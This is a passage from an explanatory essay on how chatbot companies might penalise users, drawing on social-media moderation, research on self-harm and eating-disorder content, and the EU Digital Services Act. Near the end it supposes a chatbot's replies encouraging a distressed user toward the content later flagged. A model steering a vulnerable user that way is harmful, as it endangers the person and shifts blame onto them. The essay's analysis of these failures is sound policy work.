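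Chatbot companies would find this harder. Wikipedia's edits are public, but OpenAI, which missed the second account in the Tumbler Ridge case, would have to compare private conversations. It would also have far more accounts to search, and two students asking about the same homework might look like the same person. This is another reason to search only for people whom reviewers have already judged dangerous.

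### When the person at risk wrote the post

Most platform rules protect other people from whoever breaks them. Someone who breaks a self-harm rule may also be the person it should protect, in which case the penalty falls on the victim.

Success is also harder to measure when users are suicidal. A warning has probably done some good if fewer people search for abuse material after seeing it. But when fewer people tell a platform that they want to die, they may be safer, or they may have learned not to say so.

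Facebook faced this problem when people began to broadcast suicide attempts live. In 2017 Jennifer Guadagno, a Facebook researcher, said the company did not cut off a stream at the first mention of suicide because experts had advised that doing so too early would remove the chance for viewers to help. In moderation rules that *The Guardian* published that May, Facebook also said it did not want to censor or punish people in distress. Moderators were to remove the footage once nobody could help the person any longer, unless it was especially newsworthy.

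This policy can harm viewers. In August 2020 a man in Mississippi died during a Facebook broadcast, and copies of the video spread to TikTok, where many children came across it. A platform that waits for help to arrive risks exposing thousands of people to a death, and it can't reliably predict when waiting will work.

Facebook ends streams mainly to protect viewers, and Marek's chat has none. But that also means no friends are watching who could go to his home, so the argument for keeping a live video running doesn't automatically justify leaving a chat open.

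Removing posts about eating disorders has had mixed results. In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some tags that promoted eating disorders and putting warnings on others. Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million posts from Instagram's pro-eating-disorder communities and found that users had moved to altered versions of the tags, where participation and support were 15% to 30% higher and posts expressed more self-harm and vulnerability. The most committed users were probably the first to switch, so the restrictions did not necessarily make anyone worse, but they failed to break up the community.

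Casilli, Pailler and Tubaro (2013) mapped French-language websites about eating disorders. They warned that closing some sites can also push their users into tighter groups that health advice rarely reaches.

Some evidence also supports removing self-harm posts. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019) surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram before the first survey were more likely to report self-harm or suicidal thoughts at the second. People who are already at risk may see more of this material, which could explain part of the link. Lavis and Winter (2020) found that people who self-harm also used such posts to get support they lacked offline.

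Meta partly resolves this by penalising people who promote suicide, while generally letting people describe their own suffering and directing them to help. A chatbot provider could draw the same distinction by never giving users a strike for disclosing suicidal thoughts, however often they do so.

### What European law requires before a suspension

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, makes some of these practices mandatory. Article 23 requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, meaning content a layperson could easily recognise as illegal. Platforms must warn these users first and suspend them for a reasonable period.

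Before it suspends anyone, the platform has to assess the case individually and consider at least the following:

- the number of illegal items the person posted in a given period
- what share of everything they posted those items made up
- how serious the violations and their consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

The second factor corrects a weakness of simple counts, because ten illegal posts out of 20 suggest something very different from ten out of 10,000. A chatbot company that applied the same test would be less likely to penalise people just for writing a lot. The last factor would help the crime novelist, but only if someone reads her chats.

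Article 23 also protects platforms and the people reported to them from bad reports. A platform must suspend the handling of complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, again after a warning. If chatbot companies took outside reports like Doe's more seriously, a similar rule would discourage people from using the reporting system to harass someone.

The law does not always require a gradual approach. Platforms may set stricter rules for content connected with serious crimes, such as child sexual abuse material, and can ban people for breaking their terms of use. But they must enforce those terms proportionately and with regard for users' fundamental rights.

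Under Article 17, a company that suspends an account because of what someone posted must give specific reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and whether it used automated tools. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to automated tools. OpenAI's notice in Doe's case, which named only "Mass Casualty Weapons", would probably not have met Article 17's standard.

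Under these rules, Meta also publishes the number of account restrictions in each EU country and the reasons for them, whereas OpenAI has not promised to publish how many people it bans.

Most of these duties probably do not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. Articles 20 and 23 cover online platforms, which the DSA defines as services that store users' information and spread it to the public. Marek's chat is not public. Character.AI comes closer to that definition because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Article 23 could therefore apply to someone who keeps publishing illegal characters, but it would not apply to a teenager who tells a character that he wants to die, since that is not illegal content.

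Article 17 applies more widely because it covers any hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request. A chatbot that saves a person's messages might qualify, but it mainly generates replies, and no court seems to have settled the question. If chatbots do qualify, Article 18 would also require their providers to tell the authorities promptly when they learn of information that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Some of OpenAI's police referrals in Europe would then be legally required rather than voluntary.

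A chatbot's search function may also fall under the DSA's separate rules for search engines. The largest search engines must assess and reduce risks to public health and mental wellbeing, but Article 23's rules on suspending users do not cover search engines. The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems more directly, has no equivalent rules. A European user banned from ChatGPT by mistake may therefore have fewer rights than one blocked from Facebook for a day.

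### What changes when nobody else can read the chat

Platforms remove posts mainly to protect the people who would otherwise see them, but other users also learn from the removal. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deleting a comment in a short Facebook thread led other people to break fewer rules. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) studied 85.5 million Reddit posts and found that explanations of removals also affect people who only witness them.

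A private chat has none of these benefits. If Marek writes something threatening about his manager and the model refuses to help, no reader has been harmed and nobody else learns a rule. A strike on Facebook usually records harm that a post has done or could do to other people, while a strike against a chatbot user would mostly record a sign of what that person might do later.

This weakens the case for punishment and strengthens the case for having someone look more closely. It also affects how long a provider should keep a record. YouTube can let a strike for a rude video expire after 90 days with little risk, but someone may take eight months to plan an attack. A provider could let the penalty expire quickly and allow trained reviewers to see the record for longer, though this would mean keeping sensitive data about many harmless people.

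Chatbots also differ from platforms in who produces the dangerous content. Facebook judges posts that its users write, although its recommendation system may spread them, whereas a chatbot company's model writes half the conversation. A strike for what Marek writes at 11:30 p.m. would punish him for a conversation that the provider's product helped steer.

Reviewers should therefore read the model's replies before they record a violation. If the model encouraged the user, they could cancel the strike, offer a fresh chat and send the conversation to the team that trains the model. The company should also count the model's failures. If it counts only what users do wrong, it could suspend a thousand people without noticing that the same kind of bad reply came before each suspension.
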